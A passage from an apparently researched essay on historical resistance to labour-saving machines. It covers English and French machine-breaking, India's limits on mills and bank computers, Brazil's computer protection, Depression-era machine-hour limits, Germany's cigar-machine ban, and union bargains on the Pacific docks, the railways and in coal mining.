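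For a time there also seemed to be statistical evidence. In the abstract of a working paper first posted in 2017, Caprettini and Voth reported, without giving a figure, that the adoption of new technology and the rate of patenting "slowed down for decades" in areas affected by the riots. This result is missing from the abstract of their December 2019 draft and from both the abstract and the main text of the article published in 2020. Authors often drop results to shorten a paper, so the omission doesn't show that the finding was wrong, but later accounts that cite the published article for it are mistaken.

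Such a slowdown would be hard to prove. Riots were most common where farmers already had machines, and those farmers might have bought fewer new ones after 1830 even without the riots, because they needed fewer. Newspaper advertisements are also a poor measure after a riot, because a farmer who feared arson would be unlikely to advertise that he owned a threshing machine.

The historians' accounts are still plausible, because fear could stop farmers from using far more machines than crowds had broken. Suppose a machine saves a farmer £20 a year but raises the yearly chance of losing £500 worth of barns and grain from 1% to 6%. The extra risk costs him £25 a year on average, so he is better off threshing by hand. The threat discourages machines as a tax would, but a farmer who uses one anyway may lose food that people need instead of paying money that the government can use. Griffin reports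 that many farmers who repaired or replaced their machines after 1830 suffered arson.

Many farmers also had little to lose by giving way. The radical journalist William Cobbett argued in 1831 that threshing machines were hardly profitable, and he may have been right where many men needed winter work and wages were low. Local landholders also paid for poor relief. Suppose a farmer saved 9 shillings a week by dismissing a thresher, and the parish then had to support the man on 5 shillings. If the farmer paid a fifth of the parish's costs, he would bear only 1 shilling and other landholders would pay the other 4. This kind of externality can make firms automate too fast, and it gave neighbours a reason to want the machine gone. Small farmers also disliked the machines, because they could not afford them and had to compete with farmers who could. During riots in Norfolk in 1822, a farmer named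 Goose bribed labourers to break one.

The government's response was inconsistent at first. A court in Kent sentenced the first machine-breakers to only four days in jail, although the maximum was seven years' transportation, and Griffin thinks this encouraged others. Some magistrates and landowners asked farmers to stop using the machines. In December 1830 the Home Secretary, Lord Melbourne, told magistrates that threshing machines deserved the same protection as any other property. The authorities eventually hanged 19 people, nine of them for machine-breaking, and sent about 500 to penal colonies in Australia.

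It is hard to tell whether labourers were better off overall. Many farmers raised wages during the riots, but some cut them again within weeks. Landowners began to let small plots to labourers to grow food on, and threshing by hand provided winter work for longer. But the unemployment figures cast some doubt on the idea that rioters drove the machines out. In 1834 winter unemployment was 7.6% in places where threshing machines had spread before the riots and 5.5% elsewhere. If the machines had gone, the gap should mostly have closed. Perhaps many machines had survived, or these places had always had less winter work. The figures are also rough, since they cover only about 600 parishes.

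### Fear of revolution in France

Horn thinks workers had a much greater effect in France, even though they had broken fewer machines there before the 1780s. British manufacturers could count on soldiers and courts, but French manufacturers had seen attacks on machines become part of a revolution. Horn argues that for many years afterwards this "threat from below" discouraged them from mechanising.

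In 1785 two men from Liège, in what is now Belgium, brought mechanical hammers for forging musket barrels to Saint-Étienne, an industrial town near Lyon. The hammers would have eliminated one stage of the work, and local metalworkers, backed by the town council, drove the men out. Over the next four years, metalworkers, ribbon makers and miners acted at least seven times to stop new machines or expel the foreigners who had brought them. Horn contrasts this with Hargreaves, who, after two attacks on his spinning jennies, moved to another English district known for breaking machines. An English manufacturer could take that risk because the authorities were likely to help.

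Horn's theory explains why a few riots could matter so much, but the economic historian Robert Allen explained France's slower adoption of the jenny by wages. In research published in 2009, he estimated that Britain had about 20,000 jennies around 1790 and France only about 900. Most of that gap must have opened before fear of the revolution could have had any effect. British spinners earned more relative to the price of a jenny, which made the machine a better investment in Britain. Allen calculated a yearly return of 38% there and 2.5% in France. Other economists have since disputed the French figure, arguing that a spinner who worked full-time on the machine would have earned enough to justify buying it.

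Horn notes that French manufacturers, with help from the state, were installing machines faster than ever just before 1789. This partly supports his theory, since something must have interrupted them. But the revolution also brought inflation, conscription and more than twenty years of war, and it cut France off from British machines and mechanics. Fear of workers probably made manufacturers more cautious, but its effect is hard to separate from everything else that kept them from investing. Horn's later book, *The Path Not Taken* (2006), argues that state intervention led France to industrialise differently from Britain, and that the revolution was good for the French economy on the whole. On that view, slower mechanisation at first did not prevent France from growing rich.

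### What historians make of the resistance

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian, argues in *The Lever of Riches* (1990) that resistance to new technology helps explain why inventive societies have usually stagnated after a time. People whose skills or money are tied to an old method try to block a new one, and they often succeed when guilds or rulers support them. Mokyr considers Britain an exception because its government generally refused to give in. After the Lancashire riots of 1779, magistrates meeting at Preston resolved that destroying machines would only move them to other countries. Parliament had already made destroying a mill a capital crime.

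Mokyr's case rests on many examples from different countries and centuries, including the bans on the ribbon loom. But disputes over machines left more records than quiet acceptance did, so resistance may look more common and powerful than it was. Historians also disagree about guilds. Some guilds blocked machines, but the economic historian S. R. Epstein argued that guilds also trained skilled workers and spread new techniques as journeymen moved between towns.

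Horn criticises Mokyr for underestimating what English machine-breakers achieved. The disagreement is partly about scale. Wiltshire clothiers who went without gig mills until after 1815 might otherwise have adopted them much earlier, but Yorkshire clothiers were using them in the meantime, so the British industry as a whole lost less time. Resistance will therefore tend to look like a success in a study of one county and a failure in a study of the whole country.

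In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey tries to explain why the British government sided with manufacturers when earlier rulers had often protected workers. For a monarch who feared riots, a machine that displaced people had few benefits and an obvious danger. Frey thinks this changed because merchants and manufacturers gained political influence, and because Britain came to depend on trade, which made falling behind foreign competitors a greater danger than unrest at home. His evidence is mainly that governments went from issuing bans to sending troops. The change was slower in the countryside than in Parliament. In the 1720s royal commissioners sided with weavers against clothiers in the West Country, and in 1830 some magistrates were still asking farmers to give up their threshing machines.

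In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue instead that inventors and employers choose what kind of machines to develop, and that when workers have little power, employers tend to choose machines that replace or control them. In their account, British workers shared widely in the gains from industry only after the mid-nineteenth century, when unions and political reform had given them more influence and newer industries, such as the railways, had created many kinds of work.

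Some machine-breakers seemed to care which machines were used. A crowd around Blackburn in 1779 destroyed jennies with more than 24 spindles, which suited factories, and spared the smaller ones that a family could use at home. The Luddites at Bulwell also spared ordinary stocking frames. These workers distinguished between machines, but that doesn't show that the ones they preferred could have made cloth as cheaply. Acemoglu and Johnson support their argument with historical cases and an economic model, but neither can show how British industry would have developed if workers had been more powerful.

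Frey, Acemoglu and Johnson rely on Allen's evidence about wages. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), Allen combined estimates of national output with wages and prices for different groups of workers. He found that output per worker in Britain rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose only 12%. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose 90% and real wages rose 123%.

| | Output per worker | Real wages |
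|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

The first row is the best evidence that most workers waited a long time to benefit from industrialisation. Its exact figures depend on which wages and prices are used, and the economic historian Gregory Clark, using other records, found that real wages began to rise earlier. Low pay also had causes other than machines. The population more than doubled in those sixty years, and war and bad harvests made food expensive.

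The evidence also doesn't show that slower mechanisation would have raised wages. Allen attributes the long pause in wage growth to a shortage of capital. New machines made investment very profitable, so profits grew as a share of income, and wages caught up only when owners had reinvested enough of those profits to equip the growing workforce. Mill had described something similar in his example of the farmer whose savings gradually restored the fund for wages. If Allen is right, slowing the machines would have reduced the profits that funded this investment, and wages might have taken longer to recover. But the recovery came too late for many people who had opposed the machines. A cropper who was 30 and out of work in 1817, for example, would have been 53 by 1840.

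## What happened when twentieth-century governments restricted machines?

Twentieth-century governments had factory registers, excise inspectors and import licences, so they could restrict a machine more precisely than the emperors who banned the ribbon loom. For example, they could stop large firms from buying it while still allowing small ones to. India restricted its cotton mills this way for about thirty years to protect handloom weavers, but most of the market the mills lost went to small workshops with electric looms.

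### India's cotton mills

When India became independent in 1947, large mills wove most of its cotton cloth, but far more people wove by hand than in the mills. During the Second World War, the mills supplied the army and export markets while imports dried up, and the government looked to hand weavers to clothe everyone else. Scroll.in, an Indian news site, traces the later policy to that period. Hand weaving was also the largest source of rural work after farming.

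The government added several protections for hand weavers in the 1950s. It reserved some kinds of cloth for them, including certain saris. It put an extra tax on mill cloth and spent the money on hand weaving. In 1956 it froze the number of looms in the mills, with exceptions mainly for exports. It also taxed yarn at a lower rate if it was sold in hanks, the loose coils hand weavers use, and subsidized customers who bought handwoven cloth.

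These restrictions did not stop people from setting up a few electric looms, known as powerlooms, in a shed. According to The Wire's *Handlooms Are Dying and It's Because of Our Failure to Protect Them*, the excise law treated powerlooms like handlooms until 1955 and exempted any unit with fewer than five looms, so owners split their businesses into small units. The machines were also easy to buy despite India's restrictions on textile machinery imports, because Indian firms had begun to make their own.

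An example with invented prices shows why the tax on mills did so little for hand weavers. Suppose a metre of cloth costs 10 rupees to make in a mill, 11 in a powerloom workshop and 14 on a handloom. Without a tax, the customer buys from the mill. A tax of 2 rupees a metre raises the mill's price to 12, so the customer buys from the workshop instead. For the handloom cloth to be cheapest, the government would have to tax mill cloth by more than 4 rupees a metre and workshop cloth by more than 3.

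Workshops could also get the cheap yarn. Powerlooms use yarn wound onto cones, but rewinding a hank is not difficult. Officials took this diversion seriously, and NIPFP's *Hank Yarn Diversion to the Powerloom* (2014) describes a national survey of weavers, cooperatives and yarn traders on the subject. NABARD, India's rural development bank, reports that mills were not meeting a requirement to make half their yarn in hanks. It also found that weavers' cooperatives, through which the government delivered much of its help, had attracted only 30% of weavers in four decades.

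Exemptions for small owners caused trouble again when the government reserved more fabrics for hand weavers in 1985. The Supreme Court of India (1993), which upheld the reservation, noted that people with up to four powerlooms were exempt at first. They passed their cloth to larger powerloom owners, and once it reached the market nobody could tell where it came from.

India's government restricted weaving machines in mills, but the machines spread in firms outside them. Mills wove about four-fifths of the country's cotton cloth in 1951, about two-fifths by 1980 and about a twentieth by the early 2000s. There were roughly 24,000 powerlooms outside the mills in the early 1950s. A 2013 survey cited in technicaltextiles.in's *Powerloom Sector in India's Textiles* estimated that there were 2.4 million, with about 4.4 million workers.

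The owners of these workshops gained most, and some of them were former hand weavers. What happened to the people who kept weaving by hand is less clear. In the debate recorded in the *New Textile Policy* (1985) of the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, a speaker said that 7.5 million people worked in the handloom sector, 3.2 million with powerlooms and 1.3 million in mills. The Embassy of India, Tokyo's undated *Brief on Handloom* gives a later figure of over 2.3 million women, more than 70% of handloom workers. That implies a total of around 3.3 million, less than half the 1985 number, although the two counts may not cover the same people.

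Hand weaving might have shrunk faster without protection. Hand weavers kept a market for elaborate saris and other cloth that early powerlooms made badly, and reserving such cloth for them probably helped them more than taxing the mills did. The official output figures can't show whether protection slowed the decline, because statisticians estimated handloom production from deliveries of hank yarn and could therefore count cloth woven from that yarn on powerlooms as handwoven.

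The policy also hurt mill workers by replacing some of the industry's better jobs with worse ones. Mill workers had unions and relatively good wages, while powerloom workers often worked twelve-hour shifts for much less. When about 250,000 Bombay mill workers went on strike in 1982, many owners sent their weaving out to powerlooms and never took all the strikers back.

Customers had less cloth than they might have had. According to the CIA's *India's Cotton Textile Industry*, output grew by more than 8% a year from 1951 to 1955, then by 1% a year over the next five years and 3% a year over the five after that. Over the 1960s, output grew more slowly than the population, even though national income was rising fairly steadily. The CIA blamed inconsistent government policy. Poor cotton harvests in the mid-1960s must also have contributed, so the cap on looms doesn't explain the whole slowdown.

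The government ended the cap in 1985, when it decided to treat mills and powerlooms more equally. Apparel Resources, a trade publication, reports that the government removed most of the differences in excise duty from 2004 onwards, while 11 items remained reserved for hand weavers. By then the mills had lost most of their weaving business. Thirty years of restrictions had changed who owned the machines and what their workers earned, but machines still ended up doing most of the weaving.

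### Reserving products for small firms

India also protected small manufacturers outside textiles. In 1967 it reserved 47 products for them, and by 1996 the list had grown to more than 1,000. The government believed that small firms would employ more of the country's surplus workers. Because the government defined a small firm by the value of its equipment, the policy in effect limited machines. By 1999 a factory qualified as small only if its plant and machinery were worth no more than 10 million rupees, about $230,000 at the time. An owner who bought a better machine could lose the right to make a reserved product. Large firms that already made one could continue, but they could not increase output unless they exported most of the increase.

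The government began removing products from the list in 1997 and removed the last in 2015. Martin, Nataraj and Harrison (2017), in *In With the Big, Out With the Small*, used the timing of these removals to measure the policy's effects. They followed registered factories from 2000 to 2007, about 30,000 in a typical year, and compared those whose product had come off the list with those whose product had not, using difference-in-differences, the method also used for South Korea's tax credit. They looked separately at factories that had made the product while it was protected and factories that started making it afterwards.

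| Change after the product came off the list | Factories already making it | Factories that took it up |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | −2.1% | +7.6% |
| Output | −1.8% (could be chance) | +26% |
| Average pay | No clear change | +7.3% |

Among the factories already making the product, the smaller ones shrank, while those that had been constrained by the equipment limit grew. Protection had therefore preserved some jobs in small factories but prevented others elsewhere. Martin and co-authors also compared districts and found that one with average exposure, where products covering 7.6% of employment came off the list, ended up with about 6% more factory jobs than one with no exposure. They found no significant change in employment at unregistered workshops, so the new jobs do not seem to have replaced informal ones.

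The district figure means almost eight new jobs for every ten existing jobs in the affected products, far more than the changes inside factories would produce. New factories could explain some of the difference, because before-and-after comparisons of the same factory leave them out. But some of those factories might otherwise have opened in another district, in which case the national gain was smaller.

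The choice of products could also have biased the results, for instance if officials first removed products whose makers were already growing. Martin and co-authors found no sign of different trends before the change, and no effect when they tested false dates. This is reasonably good evidence that the reservations did not raise total employment, although raising it was the main argument for having them.

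*The Reservation Laws in India and the Misallocation of Production Factors* (García-Santana and Pijoan-Mas, 2014) estimates how much the laws reduced output. In its model, some managers can run much larger factories than others, and a size limit wastes the talent of the best ones. The damage is smaller because some of them move to industries without a limit. When the model is fitted to India in 2001, removing every reservation raises output per worker by 6.8% in manufacturing and 2% in the whole economy. These are one-time, permanent gains, not increases in yearly growth. Only 2 percentage points of the 6.8% gain come from using labour and equipment more efficiently. Most of the rest presumably comes from giving each worker more equipment, which the law had limited.

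Neither estimate includes everything customers lost. Pahurkar and Soundararajan (2026) point out in *When Protection Ends* that removing such protection can also change the price, quality and variety of goods, and that economists have little evidence on these effects combined.

### Computers in Indian banks

India's limits on bank computers are a clearer case of slowing automation, because their supporters were worried about clerical jobs. A 1966 agreement let banks use accounting machines for certain tasks, but unions still resisted them. The Reserve Bank of India's *Report of the Committee on Mechanisation in Banking Industry* (1984) records that organisations in India installed about 100 computers between 1967 and 1971, only two of them in banking. The state-owned Life Insurance Corporation had begun using a computer earlier, in 1963, but its employees in Calcutta then blocked a second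 one for years.

In 1981 an industrial tribunal allowed India's central bank, the Reserve Bank, to use computers as long as they displaced no more than 10% of its staff. According to the Lok Sabha's *Written Answers* (1984), 58 commercial banks and three unions signed a separate settlement on 8 September 1983. It kept most machines out of rural branches and allowed each bank only one large computer in any town or city. Banks could not dismiss anyone because of a machine and had to find displaced staff other work in the same place.

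A new agreement in March 1987 went into remarkable detail. The Reserve Bank of India's *Report of the Committee on Computerisation in Banks* (1989) lists its terms for the electronic ledger machines used in branches:

- A machine could have no more than 256 kilobytes of memory.
- It had to stand alone and do one job, such as savings accounts or payroll.
- Only city branches with at least 1,000 transaction slips a day could have one, or 750 in smaller banks.
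- All the banks together could install up to 3,500 machines by September 1987 and 5,700 by September 1989.
- Operators received an extra 350 rupees a month.

The central bank had originally planned for 30,000 machines by 1989. By September of that year, banks had installed 4,776, or 16% of the plan, and only 3,409 were in live use. The agreements clearly slowed adoption, but they weren't the only cause, since banks were about 900 machines short even of the number the unions had accepted. Many branches had no space for the equipment or no reliable electricity, and suppliers had to write software for each bank.

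Bank employees were in little danger of losing their jobs at the time. Their number had risen from 220,000 in 1969 to 594,000 in 1980 as banks opened thousands of branches. Computers instead threatened future hiring, a concern the unions had raised before the tribunal. When the finance minister promised the Lok Sabha (1990) that no bank would dismiss staff after computerising, another member immediately asked about new recruits. The delay may therefore have most benefited young people not yet hired, in a country where a bank job was secure and hard to get.

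Customers and managers put up with slow service. More than a third of branches were seriously late in balancing their books, and the central bank received some monthly figures six months late. A cheque drawn on a bank in another city could take four weeks to clear. That fell to about one week after the central bank computerised clearing between Bombay, Delhi, Calcutta and Madras. Computers would not have ended all the delays, since branches also had to fill in about 1,300 forms a year, many of them with the same information.

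The limits on computers in Indian banks weakened in the 1990s. New private banks used computers from the start, and India's anti-corruption commission told state-owned banks to computerise 70% of their business by January 2001. The state-owned banks cut staff by paying employees to retire voluntarily rather than dismissing them, and about 100,000, roughly a tenth of the total, left this way in 2000–01. The restrictions had delayed widespread use of computers by ten years or more.

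### Import duties that were meant to build an industry

Many governments have made labour-saving machines more expensive by taxing or blocking imports, but seldom to slow automation. Usually they wanted people to use machines and local firms to learn to make them. If such a policy works, machines become easier to get. This happened with textile equipment in India, where import restrictions helped create the local suppliers from whom workshop owners could buy looms.

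India's controls on imported computers protected Indian computer makers, but a minister told the Lok Sabha (1987) that the approval process was also meant to safeguard workers' interests. It is difficult to separate the effect of those safeguards from the effect of the wish for self-sufficiency.

Brazil's policy aimed almost entirely to build a domestic industry. In 1977 its military government began to reserve the market for small computers for Brazilian companies, though foreign firms such as IBM could still make mainframes there. Luzio and Greenstein (1993), in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*, collected newspaper price lists for 513 Brazilian models from 1984 to 1992. They estimated how much buyers paid for features such as memory and disk space, and used those estimates to compare the prices of equivalent machines in Brazil and the United States.

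A typical Brazilian computer in 1984 cost 87% more than an equivalent American one. Luzio and Greenstein describe the usual gap as 70% to 100%, but in their yearly figures it was only 18% in 1987 and 27% in 1988. Those later figures are less reliable because the researchers had to convert prices at the official exchange rate, which the government sometimes froze. In 1985 Brazilian buyers got about as much computer for their money as Americans had in mid-1981. Across the whole period, Brazilian buyers were three to five years behind.

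This is close to what the delay formula for an automation tax would give. Before 1990, Brazilian computer prices fell by about 18% a year, and at that rate an 87% price gap equals a delay of about three and a half years. However, the lag measures what buyers could get for their money, and is weak evidence of how many computers firms used. Many people avoided the restrictions by buying smuggled machines, which by some estimates made up 65% of the personal computer market in 1991. Large companies and government offices couldn't do this because they were too easy to raid.

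Luzio and Greenstein also estimated what the policy cost buyers of legal machines:

loss = *kS*(1 + *kε*/2)

*S* is what buyers spent, *k* is the share they would have saved at American prices, and *ε* is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%, which Luzio and Greenstein took to be 1.5. In 1984 buyers spent $126.5 million and could have saved 46.6% of it, or $59 million. They would also have bought more computers at lower prices, and the lost benefit from those adds about $21 million, for a total loss of $80 million. For 1984 to 1988 the loss was $716 million, or 33% of spending. In the published version of 1995, Luzio and Greenstein put it at close to 20%. Some of the buyers' loss was profit for Brazilian manufacturers, so the country as a whole lost less.

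The restrictions also made it more expensive to automate factories. Exporters such as carmakers complained that computer-controlled machine tools were hard to get. But no one had designed the policy to protect machinists or typists, and Luzio and Greenstein do not measure what happened to their jobs. Brazil also had a debt crisis and very high inflation in the 1980s, which would have discouraged investment under any computer policy.

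The workers the policy protected were the engineers at Brazilian computer firms. President Fernando Collor, who took office in 1990, promised to end the protection by late 1992. Buyers waited for imports, prices began to fall by about 15% a quarter, and many engineers lost their jobs or became sales representatives for joint ventures with foreign companies. The policy helps show what a large price increase costs buyers, but it is weak evidence on whether slowing automation helps the people machines replace.

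### Limits on machine hours in the United States

In the Depression, the United States government limited how long some factories could run their machines. The National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933 let each industry draw up a code with the force of law. The codes set minimum wages and shortened the working week. They also set up cartels, as Neumann and Taylor (2012) note in *The Behavior of the Labor Market between Schechter and Jones & Laughlin*. The aim was to share out work and stop prices from falling. Sharing work mattered more because, as the International Labour Office pointed out at the time, the country had no general unemployment insurance.

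The cotton textile code, which took effect in July 1933, limited most workers to 40 hours a week and machines to 80, or two shifts. Its supporters hoped the industry would employ 100,000 more people than in 1929. The limit on workers' hours could create jobs, but the limit on machine hours moved work from busy mills to idle ones and helped keep prices up, without increasing the number of workers needed to make a yard of cloth. Without the machine limit, a mill that needed 50 weavers at a time could run three shifts and employ 150 people. With it, the mill could run only two shifts and employ 100, and customers who still wanted the cloth it no longer made would have to buy it from another mill.

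Some codes also restricted new capacity. The pencil code divided the market among existing manufacturers and set nothing aside for factories that opened later. Such a rule slows the spread of machines that newcomers would have installed, but it doesn't necessarily stop existing firms from replacing old equipment with machines that need fewer workers. The higher minimum wages gave firms another reason to do so. The codes could therefore have slowed automation in some factories and sped it up in others, but they lasted less than two years, too short a time to see much of either effect.

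Cotton workers did not always benefit from the limits. The official *Codes of Fair Competition* list temporary orders that cut machine hours further for makers of bed sheeting, fine cloth, yarn and other goods. In June 1934, one order cut hours in much of the industry by a quarter for twelve weeks. Workers lost pay along with the hours, and their union threatened to strike. About 400,000 textile workers walked out that September, partly because employers were making each person tend more machines. Customers paid higher prices. The Supreme Court struck down the act in May 1935, which ended the limits.

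### Germany's ban on cigar machines

In 1933 Germany's new Nazi government banned cigar-making machines by law. The country had around 130,000 cigar workers in 1929, most of whom rolled cigars by hand, and firms in Sweden and the Netherlands were exporting machines that could replace them. *Machine Shop*, a museum text about the cigar industry in Baden, explains that the government wanted to save jobs and use that as propaganda. The government had taken power during a crisis that *Die Wirtschaftsgesetzgebung seit 1933* (1936), a survey by the Berlin research institute DIW, called sharper than any before.

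The ban seems to have worked almost completely. Later in the decade, Baden's factories still made all their cigars by hand except cheroots, a simpler kind with cut ends. Enforcement was probably easy, because the machines were large and mostly foreign and tax officials already supervised tobacco factories. Indian officials, by contrast, had to keep track of looms in thousands of sheds. Also, no other kind of German firm could legally use the machines and take the business.

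The ban kept the workers employed, but at low pay. About nine in ten tobacco workers in Baden were women, often in villages with few other jobs. They had little chance to bargain for higher pay because the government had abolished independent unions in May 1933. The government's concern for these jobs was limited, since it also offered loans to newly married couples on condition that the wife gave up work.

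No estimate of the cost to smokers or manufacturers is as detailed as the Indian or Brazilian estimates, but the cost must have risen as the economy recovered. A cigar roller replaced by a machine in 1933 would probably have stayed unemployed, but by 1938 rearmament had created a shortage of workers and she could have found another job. By then the law, written for a time of mass unemployment, was keeping tens of thousands of people in work that a machine could do, yet it stayed in force until the 1950s.

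The restriction on machines did not preserve the small firms permanently. West Germany had 2,912 tobacco manufacturers in 1949 and 1,969 by late 1953, and most of those that closed were small and medium-sized cigar makers. In 1950 the number of firms fell by 6% while the number of factory workers rose by 23%, so larger factories were already replacing small firms before machines had displaced many people.

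## What did unions and employers gain by agreeing on the pace?

Governments that restricted looms and cigar machines made the decision for both workers and employers. A strong union can instead agree to mechanisation in exchange for concessions from the employer. Lisa Kresge, a labour researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Fortune (2024) that unions care about how employers use technology and who loses from it, and do not object to the technology itself.

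### What a work rule is worth

Suppose a contract requires ten dockworkers for a job, each earning $50,000 a year. A machine that costs $80,000 a year would let six people do it, so the employer would save $200,000 in wages and end up $120,000 ahead. If the four who leave can earn $30,000 each elsewhere, they lose a total of $80,000 a year. The employer could pay them $100,000 a year to give up the ten-worker requirement, and both sides would gain. But if they could earn only $10,000 each elsewhere, they would lose $160,000, more than the employer's $120,000 gain, so the two sides could not agree on a payment and the employer would not bring in the machine.

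If people's pay elsewhere reflects what they produce there, the second machine would also make the economy poorer. A bargain can therefore let in machines that make the economy richer and keep out those that make it poorer, without anyone calculating the right tax, and the workers get the money instead of the government. This works only if the union can refuse. Without the rule, the employer would buy the machine in both cases and pay the workers nothing. The bargain also doesn't account for customers, job applicants and rival firms, who take no part in it.

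### The Pacific docks in 1960

In the 1950s, dockworkers on the American Pacific coast had many rules that created extra work. When cargo arrived on a pallet, they could insist on unloading it onto the dock and stacking it again before it went aboard. The rules required eight men in a ship's hold, and in some ports four of them rested while the other four worked.

The dockworkers' union, led by Harry Bridges, was willing to sell these rules for two reasons, according to Keesling's *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (1979). High handling costs were driving coastal cargo onto lorries and trains, and the union feared that the government would eventually impose something worse. In 1957 its leaders informally decided to let employers "buy out the property rights" that members had in the rules.

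The two sides signed the main agreement on 18 October 1960. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) gives its terms. Employers could use labour-saving machines and no longer had to hire "unnecessary men", with these changes among others:

- Cargo that arrived on a pallet could go aboard without dockworkers restacking it.
- The hold needed only four men when machines moved the cargo, though it still needed six to unload by hand and eight to load by hand.
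- The old limit on the weight of each load no longer applied to new methods of work.
- If the two sides disagreed about how many people a new method needed, the employer could use its own number until an arbitrator decided.

The employers promised not to impose an onerous workload on anyone. They also agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million. The yearly payment was about 5% of what they spent on dock labour in 1960. Part of the money guaranteed dockworkers a minimum weekly income if new methods reduced their hours, but not if trade declined. The rest paid for benefits such as early retirement. If the union broke the agreement by stopping work, employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day, nearly the whole daily cost of the fund.

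Dockworkers soon handled much more cargo per hour. The economist Paul Hartman, in *Collective Bargaining and Productivity* (1969), found that productivity rose by a third within five years. The gain came mostly from employers dropping inefficient practices rather than buying machines. Keesling's figures, which count bulk cargo such as grain at a fifth of its weight, show a similar rise and a much larger one later.

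| | 1960 | 1965 | 1970 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo, million tons | 19.9 | 26.7 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Hours worked, million | 23.8 | 24.4 | 19.7 | 12.0 |
| Labour cost per hour | $4.13 | $5.31 | $6.94 | $15.53 |
| Labour cost per ton | $4.94 | $4.85 | $3.46 | $3.31 |

Between 1960 and 1965 cargo grew by 34%, slightly faster than productivity, so there was as much work as before. The income guarantee turned out to be unnecessary, and the dockworkers eventually shared out the money set aside for it.

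Employers saved much more on labor than they paid into the fund. At 1960 productivity, the cargo they handled from 1961 to 1965 would have taken about 19 million more hours of work and cost them roughly $96 million more. They paid $27.5 million into the fund over a slightly longer period. The saving doesn't account for what they spent on equipment, but Hartman's finding suggests that equipment contributed little to the productivity gain. Because the union had agreed to a fixed sum, it had no automatic share in the savings when they turned out larger than expected.

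The bargain also sped up mechanisation. The old rules had slowed it, and the employers were paying to get rid of them.

### When containers arrived

When the two sides renewed the agreement in 1966, employers raised their payments to $6.9 million a year and the union gave up the income guarantee. Much of the money now went to older men who agreed to leave. A dockworker aged 62 or over with 25 years of service could retire with $13,000, more than a year's pay. For each month he stayed on after qualifying, he lost $83.33 of it, up to a total of $3,000.

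This would have suited a gradual decline in work, but shipping containers spread quickly in the late 1960s. Hours of dock work fell by more than half between 1966 and 1977, even though cargo kept growing. The 1960 agreement had also assumed that cargo would be sorted and stacked on the docks, and it reserved that work for union members. With containers, exporters could pack their cargo at an inland warehouse, where the employer might have no contract with the dockworkers.

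In July 1971 the dockworkers began their first major strike since 1948, partly over who would pack and unpack containers. It lasted 134 days in total, with a break while a court order forced them back to work. The 1972 settlement guaranteed them 36 hours' pay a week. Employers agreed to fund this through a charge of $1 a ton on containers loaded or unloaded within fifty miles of a port. Unlike the fixed payments of 1960, this charge would raise more money as containers took over more of the work.

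Dockworkers who kept their jobs did well. Labour costs per hour nearly quadrupled between 1960 and 1977, while American consumer prices roughly doubled. Keesling calculates that higher productivity saved almost $4.1 billion in labour costs over those years. The agreement did not cause all of this, since ports in many countries switched to containers under quite different contracts.

Air Freight News, a trade publication, argues that the agreement helped Pacific ports profit from containers while resistance held back eastern ports. But the first regular container service started from Newark, New Jersey, in 1956, and growing trade with Asia would have favoured Pacific ports under any contract.

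### Firemen on diesel locomotives

American railway unions kept a staffing rule for decades instead of giving it up in return for payment. The fireman on a steam locomotive tended the fire and the boiler. Diesel locomotives have neither, but in 1937 the railways agreed to keep a fireman on most of them. The union argued that a second person in the cab made trains safer and could take over if the driver fell ill.

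The rule did little to slow the spread of diesels, which used less fuel and needed far fewer repairs. By 1960 they had replaced almost every steam locomotive on the main lines. The rule preserved one job in the cab, but it did not cover repair-shop workers, many of whom lost their jobs.

In 1962 a presidential commission concluded that freight and yard trains did not need firemen. Railways and unions still couldn't agree, and in August 1963 Congress ordered them into arbitration to prevent a national strike. The arbitrators let railways eliminate 90% of firemen's jobs on those trains. Men with at least ten years' service could generally keep their jobs until they retired or left. The railways could dismiss men with less than two years' service if they gave them severance pay, but had to offer most of the others comparable work before removing them. The two sides kept arguing after the ruling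 expired in 1966, until they agreed in 1972 to phase out the remaining jobs by attrition.

A buyout could have been cheaper than keeping the firemen on. Suppose a railway paid a fireman $6,000 a year for work it didn't need, and he could have earned $4,000 doing something useful. Paying him $3,000 a year to leave would have made him $1,000 a year better off and saved the railway $3,000. But the firemen's union could not easily sell a rule that most of its members' jobs depended on, because doing so would have threatened the union's survival. The dockworkers' union, by contrast, expected to still have members at the ports however employers moved the cargo.

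### Forty cents a ton

John L. Lewis, who led the United Mine Workers from 1920 to 1960, accepted machines more readily than most union leaders. He thought it was better to have fewer, well-paid miners than many poor ones. In 1946 the union won a levy of five cents on each ton of coal for a welfare and retirement fund. The levy rose to 40 cents by 1952, about 8% of the price of coal at the mine. By then Lewis had made peace with the large coal companies, and the union did not resist machines that cut and loaded coal.

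The levy did nothing to slow mechanisation. A company that produced a million tons owed $400,000 whether it employed 1,000 miners or 500, which protected the fund's income when jobs disappeared. Unlike a tax on wages, the levy did not make labour more expensive relative to machines.

The fund paid pensions, treated injured miners and built ten hospitals in the Appalachian coalfields. But the number of bituminous coal miners fell from about 416,000 in 1950 to 169,000 in 1960, according to the Bureau of Mines. Coal output fell by about a fifth over the decade, partly because the railways had switched to diesel. If each miner had still produced as much as in 1950, that fall would have eliminated about 80,000 jobs. Higher output per miner accounts for the other 167,000 or so lost jobs.

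Many miners who lost their jobs also lost their benefits. In 1960 the fund stopped covering medical care for miners who had been out of work for more than a year, and soon afterwards it cut the monthly pension from $100 to $75. The fund's income depended on coal sales, so it had less to spend when laid-off miners needed it most. Lewis's agreement secured good pay for the miners who kept their jobs and a pension for many who retired, but a 40-year-old laid off in eastern Kentucky could end up with neither.

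### East and Gulf Coast ports after the 2024 strike

Automation was the hardest issue in the latest contract for American ports from Maine to Texas. Dockworkers struck for three days in October 2024 and returned to work after employers offered a 62% raise over six years. Fortune (2025) reports that this would lift top hourly pay from $39 to $63. The two sides settled the automation dispute in January 2025, and the contract runs until September 2030.

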